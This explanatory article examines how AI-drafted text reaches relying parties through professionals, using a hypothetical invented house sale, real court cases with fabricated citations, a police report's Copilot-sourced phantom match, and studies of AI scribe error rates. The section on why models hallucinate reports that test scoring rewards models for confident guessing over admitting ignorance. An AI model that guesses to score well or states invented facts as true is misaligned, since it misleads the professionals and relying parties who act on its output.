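# Reliance on AI-drafted work that passes through professionals to clients and third parties

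## What is a chain of reliance on AI-drafted work?

A chain of reliance is a line of people who each act on what the person before them handed over. Lawyers, doctors, accountants and surveyors produce documents that other people act on. A court decides a motion partly on the basis of a lawyer's brief, and a bank lends money on a surveyor's valuation. Since general-purpose chatbots reached the public in late 2022, many of these professionals have begun to use language models, which generate text in response to a written request, to write first drafts. The professional edits the draft, signs it and sends it out.

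The basic chain has four positions. A model produces an AI draft, meaning text for a person to edit or approve before anyone else uses it. An intermediary, usually the professional who asked for the draft, passes it on under their own name. A client, who commissioned the work, acts on it. Often a third party also acts on it, such as a judge, an investor, or the next doctor to open the patient's file. Clients and third parties are both relying parties because they act on the document's contents.

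### A house valuation with an invented sale

Suppose a mortgage lender hires a surveyor to value a house before lending to the buyer. Surveyors value houses largely by looking at what similar homes nearby sold for, and they call these sales comparables. The surveyor inspects the house, gives the notes to a language model and asks it to draft the report. The draft cites three comparables, two of which are real. The third has a street, date and price that fit the neighbourhood, but the sale never happened, and including it raises the valuation above what the two real sales support.

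The surveyor tidies the wording and signs the report without looking up the third sale. The lender uses the report to decide how much to lend. The buyer, who did not commission the report and has no contract with the surveyor, also reads it and takes it as confirmation that the price is fair.

The case is hypothetical but plausible. Sellars (2026), in *The responsible use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in real estate valuation*, lists false output, weaker human oversight and gaps in liability among the risks of using AI in this work. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a professional body with members worldwide, surveyed people in construction and commercial property in the first quarter of 2026 and received 3,148 responses. Storey, Sawhney and Pitman (2026), in *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026*, write that more than three-quarters of the commercial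 property respondents reported at least some AI use, and 29% reported regular use. They give no separate figure for house valuation, so the survey doesn't show how many valuations begin as AI drafts.

### How many professionals draft with AI

The most detailed figures on drafting come from the Thomson Reuters Institute, the research arm of a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. Its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,514 professionals in law, tax, corporate risk and government in 27 countries, conducted in October and November 2025. Forty per cent worked for organisations that used generative AI, up from 22% a year earlier. Among the legal professionals who used it themselves, 59% used it to draft briefs or memos, 55% correspondence and 49% contracts. The institute drew its sample from Thomson Reuters' own lists and screened out people unfamiliar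 with AI, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for the professions as a whole.

Even within law, surveys disagree about how common AI use is. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) puts use among the state's attorneys at 62%, up from 30% two years before. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) is based on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that use more than doubled from 27% in 2024, based on a survey of over 1,300 legal professionals that the legal software company 8am ran in autumn 2025. These levels are not directly comparable, because some surveys count organisations and others count individuals, and each reached different kinds of respondents. But in each survey with an earlier figure, use roughly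 doubled within one or two years.

Medicine looks similar, though the share for any one kind of document is lower. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its headline figure of 81% combines use of AI with awareness of it; 72% had brought AI into their practice for at least one task. Thirty per cent used it to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients' messages, up from 9%. A patient who goes home with AI-drafted discharge instructions is a clear example of a relying party.

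### Longer chains and reversed ones

Many chains have more than one intermediary. A junior asks a model for a draft, edits it and hands it to a senior colleague, who reviews and signs it. The senior may well assume that the junior wrote the text. Storey and colleagues record that one respondent to the RICS survey worried that newly qualified surveyors were "implementing and blindly trusting" AI. Employers often cannot see this. Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) covers a later survey of 1,816 professionals in 62 countries, conducted in March and April 2026. In that survey, 34% used AI tools that their organisation had not sanctioned, and in ways it could not see. An American chief legal officer told the Thomson Reuters Institute that people should check AI output as carefully as they check a junior associate's work. This is sensible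 advice, but the senior needs to know which pages came from a model to follow it.

Sometimes the AI text comes from the client. Someone in a dispute describes the facts to a chatbot and brings the answer to a lawyer, who reads it before writing anything. Doctors already face a similar situation. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of physicians thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients had told them so, and 29% said no patient ever had. A professional who builds on what a client brings in may be passing on an AI draft without knowing it.

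AI-drafted text also moves between firms. One firm uses AI to outline an argument and sends the outline to a second firm, which works it into a brief or report. The outline looks like a colleague's work to the second firm. Each firm can assume that the other checked it, and the client sees only the finished document.

Some chains include no professional. When people who go to court without a lawyer use chatbots to write their filings, the opponent or the judge is the first person to check the text. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of New York's rules on AI in court, cites a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which detection software flagged about 1% as AI-generated in 2023 and about 18% in 2026. An Australian lawyer complained to the Thomson Reuters Institute about error-filled chatbot letters from people without lawyers, because the firm's own client had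 to pay for the replies.

### Why a model invents a sale

The third comparable is a hallucination, a plausible falsehood that a language model states as confidently as a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

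Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so a model that has seen a birthday only once, or never, has very little to go on. The paper's proof compares producing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid, when half the statements to be judged are false. Under the proof's conditions, the error rate for producing statements is at least about twice the error rate for judging them. This gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the training text was true.

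Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

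Like a birthday, the price of a particular house on a particular day can't be worked out from a rule. Access to a register of sales helps a model a great deal, because it can look the price up. But if the search finds nothing, the model must still either leave a gap or guess. The paper's analysis applies to models with search as well as those without.

### Two kinds of error, and two ways to count them

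An error of commission is something false in the text, like the invented sale. An error of omission is something needed that the text leaves out, such as last month's sale of a cheaper house on the same street. Leaving out that sale can distort the valuation as badly as including the invented one.

The difference matters because people check what is on the page. A surveyor can look up each comparable listed there, but nothing on the page shows that a cheaper sale is missing. Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do, so reviewing the output cannot be enough "even in principle". This is a little too strong, since a surveyor who knows the street may remember the cheaper sale, but it holds well enough for unfamiliar material. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement*, give the example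 of an AI summary of a lease that misses how an unusual break clause, a term allowing one side to end the lease early, affects the client. They expect the surveyor to identify such omissions, but the surveyor can do so only by reading the lease, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

Two measures describe how well checking works. The catch rate is the share of errors reaching a reviewer that the reviewer finds and corrects. The residual error rate is the share of documents that still contain a material error after review. A material error is one large enough to affect what a reader does. If 20 out of 100 draft valuations each contain one material error and surveyors correct 15 of them, the catch rate is 75% and the residual error rate is 5%. At a second office, only two out of 100 drafts contain a material error, and surveyors correct one. Its catch rate is lower, at 50%, but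 its residual error rate is only 1%. The residual error rate measures the risk to the lender and the buyer.

Omissions make both measures hard to determine. Williams contrasts drafting with an older use of software in law, sorting a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant. Because that set is finite, lawyers can estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. There is no complete list of what a good brief or valuation should contain, so a catch rate that counts only the false statements on the page will overstate the reviewer's performance.

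### Relying on something without trusting it

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is acting on a piece of work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed the research on people who take advice from AI and found that their reliance often doesn't match their trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students called AI terrible at mathematics but used it anyway because nothing else was available at two in the morning. Researchers call it over-reliance when a person accepts wrong advice, and appropriate reliance when a person can tell right advice from wrong and acts accordingly.

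This research only partly fits the chain. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis selected, 20 used novices, and in the typical set-up one person decides whether to take a piece of AI advice. But any trust the lender and the buyer have is in the surveyor. They may think poorly of AI and still rely on an AI draft, because they do not know they are reading one.

### What a signature tells the reader

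Clients and third parties see a professional's name on the document. Sign-off is when an intermediary adopts a document as their own by signing, filing or sending it. Sawhney and colleagues describe the profession's view that a list of comparables from an AI system is an output, and becomes advice only when a surveyor applies judgement to it and takes responsibility for the result. They say this is why a client pays for a named professional's opinion instead of running the model themselves.

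The signature gives readers much less information about how the text was produced. In March 2026, New York's courts adopted a model rule on AI in filings, which individual judges may choose to apply. Williams explains that where a judge applies the rule, signing a document certifies that the signer reviewed it carefully. Readers still can't tell from the signature how long the review took.

Surveyors have more detailed rules. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the requirements that have bound RICS members since 9 March 2026. Where an AI output has a material effect on the service, someone must record in writing whether it is reliable enough to use, and a named surveyor must accept responsibility for using it. Firms that produce outputs in high volume must check random samples at regular intervals but need not examine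 each output. They remain accountable for all of them, so a firm can be answerable for a document that nobody there looked at closely. The surveyor must also tell clients in writing, beforehand, when and for what purpose AI will be used. In the valuation example the client is the lender, and the standard does not require the surveyor to tell the buyer.

Practice lags behind even this. Around the time the standard took effect, 32% of the commercial property respondents in Storey and colleagues' survey worked for organisations that did not follow it, more often because they had not heard of it than because they had yet to comply. In law and tax, the Thomson Reuters Institute reports that fewer than a third of corporate clients knew whether their outside firms used AI on their work. Four in ten law firm respondents in Bloomberg Law's *2026 State of Practice* (2026) said their firm never discloses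 lawyers' AI use on client bills. These firms might disclose it elsewhere, such as in an engagement letter.

The buyer of the house has a signed report and no practical way to tell that a model wrote it or that nobody looked up the third sale. How likely was the invented sale to appear in the draft, how likely was the surveyor to catch it, and would the lender's own checks have made much difference? Who has to answer to the lender and the buyer when the house turns out to be worth less than the report said, and does anyone in the chain still feel that the checking was their job?

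## How have AI errors passed through several people in real cases?

The surveyor's invented sale is a hypothetical example, but courts and official inquiries have traced real AI errors from one person to the next. The fullest accounts come from cases where a judge or inspector could press everyone involved to explain what they had done.

### Two law firms and one outline

In 2025 two American law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jacquelyn Lacey in a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm in a federal court in California. The two sides disagreed about which internal documents State Farm could withhold. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outsider who manages part of a case for the court. He asked each side for a short brief on the question.

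A senior lawyer at Ellis George, busy preparing for a trial, researched the law with three AI tools: CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI research tool and Google Gemini. On 9 April he emailed an outline to K&L Gates without mentioning the tools. An associate from each firm turned it into a brief. The senior lawyer said the drafters found most of the cases themselves but kept some from his outline.

A K&L Gates partner read the draft and commented on the overall argument. He later swore that he had not checked the citations because he had worked with the senior lawyer for years and did not doubt them. When Ellis George took on finalising and filing the brief, the partner presumed that this would include a citation check. The senior lawyer also assumed that someone had checked the citations, but nobody had.

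K&L Gates already had an AI policy that blocked its lawyers from using tools such as CoCounsel until they had completed training, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. But the policy controlled only which tools the firm's own lawyers could use, and the AI text reached them by email as a colleague's outline.

The brief reached Wilner on 14 April. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The brief also attributed a long quotation to a real decision that does not contain it. Wilner (2025) wrote in *Lacey v. State Farm* that the authorities had "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him, and that he discovered the problem only because he looked them up to learn more. He had almost included them in one of his own orders.

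That afternoon Wilner asked the lawyers about two of the citations. About two hours later they sent a new version that replaced those two but still contained around half a dozen other AI errors. The covering email said the two had been included inadvertently. Wilner learned about the AI tools only after he ordered the lawyers to explain what had happened in sworn statements. He suggested that the resubmission was the worst failure, because by then the person relying on their work had specifically warned them.

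Wilner threw out the briefs and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Lacey paid none of the money. Wilner wrote that she was clearly not at fault, but still refused her the documents she was seeking.

The senior lawyer could not tell whether an AI tool had invented the citations or he had made mistakes copying his notes. Wilner attributed the false citations to AI. He accepted that they were close to right about the law, but thought this a weak excuse. Their near-accuracy may help explain why several experienced lawyers read the brief without noticing anything odd.

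### Invented cases in a judge's order

Wilner caught the citations before he ruled. In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that do not exist.

A husband obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife by publication, which courts allow when a spouse cannot be found. She had moved to Texas. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer filed a response citing seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The court refused her request in an order that cited two of those seven cases.

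The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted that order as well. In many American courts, the winning side writes a proposed order for the judge to sign. The judge starts as a reader of the lawyer's text and becomes an intermediary by signing it, which turns it into a ruling that binds other people.

The signature also made the order harder to challenge. The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Georgia Court of Appeals held that she had overcome the presumption by pointing out that the cases were fictitious (Watkins, 2025). The court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing, and fined the husband's lawyer the maximum of $2,500. The lawyer's brief on appeal had not answered the point about the fictitious cases, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented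 or irrelevant. It cited one of the invented cases to support a request that the wife pay the lawyer's fees.

The court did not determine who put the cases into the order, and wrote that it could only speculate that AI had produced the lawyer's brief. The path from her response to the judge's order is well documented, but the involvement of a language model is a strong inference.

### Research that came from the client

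The English case of Mr Al-Haroun illustrates the reversed chain, in which the AI text starts with the client. He was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company, and wanted the High Court to set aside an order giving them more time to file evidence. He researched the law himself using public AI tools, legal search engines and websites, and put the results in a witness statement. His solicitor relied on the same research in a second witness statement without checking it.

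A barrister also saw the papers. He advised against making the application but, according to the solicitor's side, did not mention that the citations were fake. Nobody had kept a note of his advice, and its exact content was disputed. He was judging whether the application was worth making, not checking its sources, and the High Court did not decide whether he should have done both.

The judge dismissed the application without a hearing. One of the court's judicial assistants checked the 45 citations put before the judge and found that 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge herself. Many of the other cases did not contain the passages quoted from them or did not support the argument.

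Two senior judges then considered the lawyers' conduct in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). They accepted that neither the client nor the solicitor had meant to deceive anyone, partly because a judge was bound to notice a fake ruling attributed to her. But they called it "extraordinary" that the solicitor had relied on his client for legal research, and held that checking it was the solicitor's responsibility. They referred him and his firm to their regulator.

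In the case that gave the judgment its name, a junior barrister cited five non-existent cases in a claim against a London council. The law centre that had hired her did not check them. It relied on specialist barristers and had never routinely verified their citations. When the council's lawyers queried the five cases, the law centre asked the barrister for copies. She sent none, but supplied the wording for the law centre's reply, and its staff believed that the citations contained minor errors. They learned at a hearing that the cases did not exist. The barrister denied using AI. The judges thought that either she had deliberately invented the cases, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue.

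The law centre's query and Wilner's first email failed for much the same reason. Both went back to the people who had supplied the text, who replied with a small correction.

### A football match that never took place

The best-documented AI error in the West Midlands Police case was a single sentence, and none of the people who passed it on were lawyers. In November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on sports grounds, took advice from the police and on 16 October recommended that Maccabi's supporters receive no tickets.

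After heavy public criticism, the group arranged to reconsider the question on 24 October. Its chair asked the police for a written report and stated that the group would rely on it as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". A senior commander prepared the report, and the top level of the force approved it. The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

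Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated at the home secretary's request. In his letter to her, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) wrote that one interviewee had traced the sentence to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He also found that some of the report's contents had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had not helped prepare the report.

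The dates don't support the conclusion that an AI error caused the ban. The imaginary match appears in a report written for a meeting eight days after the original decision. Cooke watched recordings of the earlier briefings and found that the one on 16 October contained none of the written report's inaccuracies, though he thought the commanders would have had those inaccuracies in mind when they recommended the ban. A police letter of 10 October had also given the group's chair inaccurate claims about Maccabi supporters' behaviour in Amsterdam in 2024, and Cooke did not trace those claims to AI.

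According to a later report by MPs, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also began as a Copilot query, and senior officers repeated them to the safety group and to Parliament. The committee did not identify the claims because the evidence it saw was confidential, so Copilot's influence on the group's first decision is uncertain, but its output did reach the group when the decision was reconsidered.

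Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and linked only one, the imaginary match, to Copilot. One of the other seven was the claim that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told Cooke that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 when talking about a different match, in Paris. Most of the errors made Maccabi's supporters look more dangerous than the evidence suggested, which Cooke attributed to confirmation bias.

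The errors came out because someone leaked the report. *The Sunday Times* put parts of it to the Dutch police, who did not recognise them. The chief constable then told Cooke's inspectors and MPs that the force had not used AI. He blamed a Google search (Al-Monitor, *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*, 2026) before admitting in a letter to MPs on 14 January 2026 that the source was Copilot. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief behind Maccabi*, 2026). He was no longer chief constable by the time the committee published its findings in February.

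### Reports that governments bought

Consulting firms sell research to clients who often lack the time or expertise to repeat it. Deloitte's Australian firm charged the federal employment department about A$440,000 to review the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the review in July 2025. In October, the Associated Press reported that the review cited nonexistent academic work and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

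Neither Deloitte nor the department had noticed the errors. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, saw that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that the firm had used a language model. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected.

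The next month, The Independent, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, reported false citations in a health workforce plan that had cost the provincial government nearly C$1.6 million. Some attributed papers to real researchers who had not written them. Deloitte Canada replied that AI had not written the report but had helped with a small number of citations, and it also stood by its recommendations.

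The recommendations may well be sound, but a government pays for evidence partly so that it can defend its decisions to other people, and it cannot defend them with an invented study.

### After someone accepts the error

An error that survives review can spread further because later readers find it in a more authoritative source. Legal publishers discovered this in June 2023 after *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case of its kind, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned the lawyers and attached the text of one invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an illustration. He marked the text with a warning not to cite it.

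Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, copied the text in anyway. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), by a librarian who was refreshing both sites that night, reports that each database displayed the invented case with working links from its citations to other invented cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with a picture of it and added disclaimers.

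Lexis and Westlaw now put a warning on rulings that discuss fake citations and try not to link those citations to anything. By 5 June 2026 Lexis had labelled 889 such rulings and Westlaw 797. The label can take a day or two to appear on Westlaw. Both databases have occasionally linked an invented case to a real one with the same citation, so a reader who clicks the link reaches an unrelated ruling.

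*Varghese*, the best-known fake case, has not spread far. Only one other court has cited it, as a warning, whereas Lexis counts 289 citations of Castel's ruling in *Mata*. But Castel announced that *Varghese* was false. An order that cites an invented case as good law, as the Georgia trial order did, does not alert a publisher's editors that the case is fake. In another example, a California appeal court reversed the judgment in *H. C. v. Contreras* in May 2026. Charlotin, who keeps a public database of such decisions, lists both a lawyer and a judge in that case as having used AI.

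Errors also persist outside the courts. An officer told Cooke that West Midlands Police had based its main messages to the media on the commander's report. Senior officers later repeated claims from the Copilot query to MPs who were investigating whether the force's evidence was accurate.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the HEC Paris business school, started a database in April 2025 to find out how common AI hallucinations were in court. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database covers dozens of countries, but its coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

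Charlotin's database normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though Charlotin makes an exception for some judicial decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. For most of the recent entries, he lists the AI tool as "implied" because nobody identified one. Other counts use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), which reached 100 cases in October 2026, includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

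Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, writes that most of Charlotin's cases involve people representing themselves, with no professional intermediary, and more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The lawyers' cases are roughly a third of the total. The proportion is higher in the United States, where the UNC librarian put it at about 40% in June 2026.

These categories are rough. When Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, examined 117 American entries listed as involving lawyers in 2025, it found that two concerned people without lawyers and one was a duplicate. More importantly, the database records which kind of party used AI but not how many people handled the text. An entry marked "lawyer" could describe someone working alone or a chain as long as the one in *Lacey*.

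Even people without lawyers sometimes pass on someone else's text. The judges in *Ayinde* described a British taxpayer who submitted nine invented tribunal decisions and said they came from "a friend in a solicitor's office". In another case, two people appealing against the enforcement of a Danish judgment got a summary of a non-existent case from what they called their legal network. The judge thought the summary read like a lawyer's work.

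The number of new cases has been falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. This is plausible, since a tool that looks up each citation can eliminate most invented cases. But some of the latest decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more rulings from recent months.

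AI mistakes may also be shifting toward kinds that the database is less likely to capture. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on rulings that other courts had set aside. Every case cited in such a brief can be real, and a judge who never sees a dropped argument has no reason to mention it.

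Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". He may be right, but his database of 2,334 cases can't confirm it, because nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-drafted text. The count also leaves out invented citations that no one noticed, and those that a court noticed but did not mention in a decision. Contracts, advice letters and house valuations rarely come before a judge, so errors in them are unlikely to be counted.

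The detailed cases have a similar bias. A special master, an opponent, a judicial assistant, a newspaper and an academic found the errors described above, and in each case they did so before the professional who was passing the work on. But an error that a lawyer deletes before filing never becomes a case, so we can't infer from these cases that professionals rarely catch AI errors. To measure how often professionals catch errors, or how often errors remain after their review, researchers would need to choose a set of documents before anyone knows which ones are wrong.

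## How often are AI drafts wrong, and how much do professionals correct?

Errors in AI drafts are easier to count in medicine than in law or surveying because many medical drafts start with a recording. An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and drafts the note that the doctor edits and signs. Researchers can compare the draft with the transcript, so they have fairly good evidence on how often medical drafts contain errors. They have much less evidence on how many of those errors doctors remove.

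### Errors in AI scribes' notes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. Of these consultations, 57 were British ones with actors as patients, 45 came from an American research collection, and 40 were written by Fox and colleagues.

Language models did most of the judging. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, usually for one particular kind of error, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately compared each of these with the note and the transcript. Both were told to reject a proposed error if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. After this, 618 findings remained, many of them duplicates. They came from 177 notes, so by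 this count 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error.

Some of these errors could seriously harm a patient. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Another note replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In 22 consultations, the third scribe left out the diagnosis the doctor had given the patient.

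The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a real clinic would often supply the patient's name, sex and the date. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The share varied from 21% to 42% between products, but the products can't be ranked fairly on this because they received the consultations in different ways.

Two doctors checked samples of the findings. One, a study author, agreed with 20 out of 21, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12 they saw. The samples also included 13 proposed errors that the models had rejected, and the doctors judged all 13 to be real. Either the models were too strict or doctors tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error, and the samples aren't enough to tell which.

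### A different instruction, a different error rate

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the count depended on the instructions. They had Claude rejudge 1,295 proposed errors from 115 of the notes with the same evidence and settings, but told it to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even something minor or arguable. Claude accepted 79.0% of the proposed errors under this lenient instruction, compared with 9.3% under the strict one.

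The share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also affected the share, but less. GPT-5.5, following the strict instruction on its own, found errors in 54.8% of the same notes, about twice Claude's figure.

Fox and colleagues argue that neither standard gives the true rate. The strict count is probably more useful to someone relying on the finished note, since a separate grading rated about three-quarters of the surviving findings as serious enough to affect treatment or safety. The lenient count is closer to the number of things a doctor might want to fix before signing. A vendor could truthfully quote either number, so an error rate means little without the standard used to count the errors.

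The strict instruction also affected which kinds of error the models confirmed. They confirmed 32.2% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript but has to use judgement to decide whether a note should have mentioned something. Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the models had rejected 10 of them because the supposedly missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

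This may help explain why omissions' share of errors varies so much between studies. Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit, but between 54% and 86% in three earlier audits that used human reviewers. The products differed too, so the reviewing standard may not account for the whole gap.

### Doctors' ratings of their own drafts

A doctor who was in the room can judge a note without a transcript. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors volunteered to use an AI scribe in July and August 2024, and it drafted 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the doctors' ratings of 356 of those drafts. The doctors usually gave their ratings on the day of the visit.

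The doctors found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the scribe had misattributed real statements or included them by mistake. About a third of the drafts had at least one problem. In 5.3%, the doctor thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One such draft contained an instruction for the patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan.

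These figures are close to the strict count in Fox and colleagues' audit, which found omissions in 15.4% of notes, but the two methods have different weaknesses. Taylor and colleagues' doctors counted as an omission anything they would have included themselves, so the figure partly reflects their personal preferences. They also couldn't report errors they didn't notice, so their ratings may be too low for the kinds of error they tend to miss.

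Other studies count sentences, which produces much smaller numbers. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI scribes, cites hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of transcript sentences. Fox and colleagues trace these figures to vendor-affiliated work in which 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences. If hallucinations were scattered at random at the 1.47% rate, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The doctors judged that 44% of the hallucinated sentences could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

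Notes and reports that doctors write themselves also contain errors. In a vendor's comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes on the same visits. The difference was smaller in a radiology test described in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025). Three radiologists rated each chest X-ray report and found a sentence that needed correcting in 12.3% of AI-generated reports and 11.0% of the originals written by radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance.

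A draft can also reproduce an error made before the model was involved. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its note and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 were mistakes in translating the patient's words, of which one scribe repeated eight and the other repeated all ten. A doctor who needs the interpreter would struggle to notice these mistakes, and an audit that assumes the interpretation is correct would count the note as accurate.

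### Errors in replies to patients

Some American health systems use language models to draft replies to messages that patients send their doctors through online portals. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied messages sent to Stanford Health Care between October 2024 and January 2025. A physician reviewed 100 of the AI drafts, with the available patient records, and found errors in 57. Nearly all of these involved clinical reasoning, a category that included advice contrary to the clinic's own procedures.

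The 57% figure comes from a sample with far more flagged drafts than usual, so it doesn't describe ordinary drafts. Chen and colleagues were testing an automated error checker, so they chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged drafts. Among all 1,570 drafts they tested, one version of the checker flagged only about 20% and another about 22%.

The sample still gives a rough lower limit for the overall error rate. If every flagged draft in it was wrong, then about 50 of the 57 faulty drafts were flagged, and the other seven came from the 50 unflagged drafts, which gives unflagged drafts an error rate of 14%. Restoring the usual mix of flagged and unflagged drafts gives an overall error rate of about one-third. This is only a guide, because it depends on one physician's judgement of 100 drafts.

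Few of the errors are likely to be dangerous. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies. In one, doctors assessed GPT-4's answers to 100 invented messages from cancer patients and judged that about 7% of the answers posed a risk of severe harm or death. GPT-4 is now old, and many of the studies in the review used it or its predecessor.

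### Errors in legal research

The best-known figure for legal AI comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The makers had advertised some of these tools as free of hallucinations, but each tool hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. The study first appeared in 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* advises lawyers to read it with caution in 2026 because the versions it tested appear to be out of date.

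LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes a newer test that also included lawyers. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, put 210 research questions to three legal AI tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Law firms and academics graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The AI tools answered 79% to 81% of the questions accurately, and the lawyers 71%. The AI tools did worse on questions that covered the law of several states. The lawyers did better than AI on about a third of the question types, mainly those that needed careful interpretation.

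These results don't show whether the tools in the 2024 study have improved, because Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part in the newer test and an inaccurate answer is not necessarily a hallucination. ChatGPT was running GPT-4, so current models may do considerably better. The test also measured answers to research questions and excluded drafting court documents, so it doesn't give an error rate for briefs.

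### What doctors change in a draft

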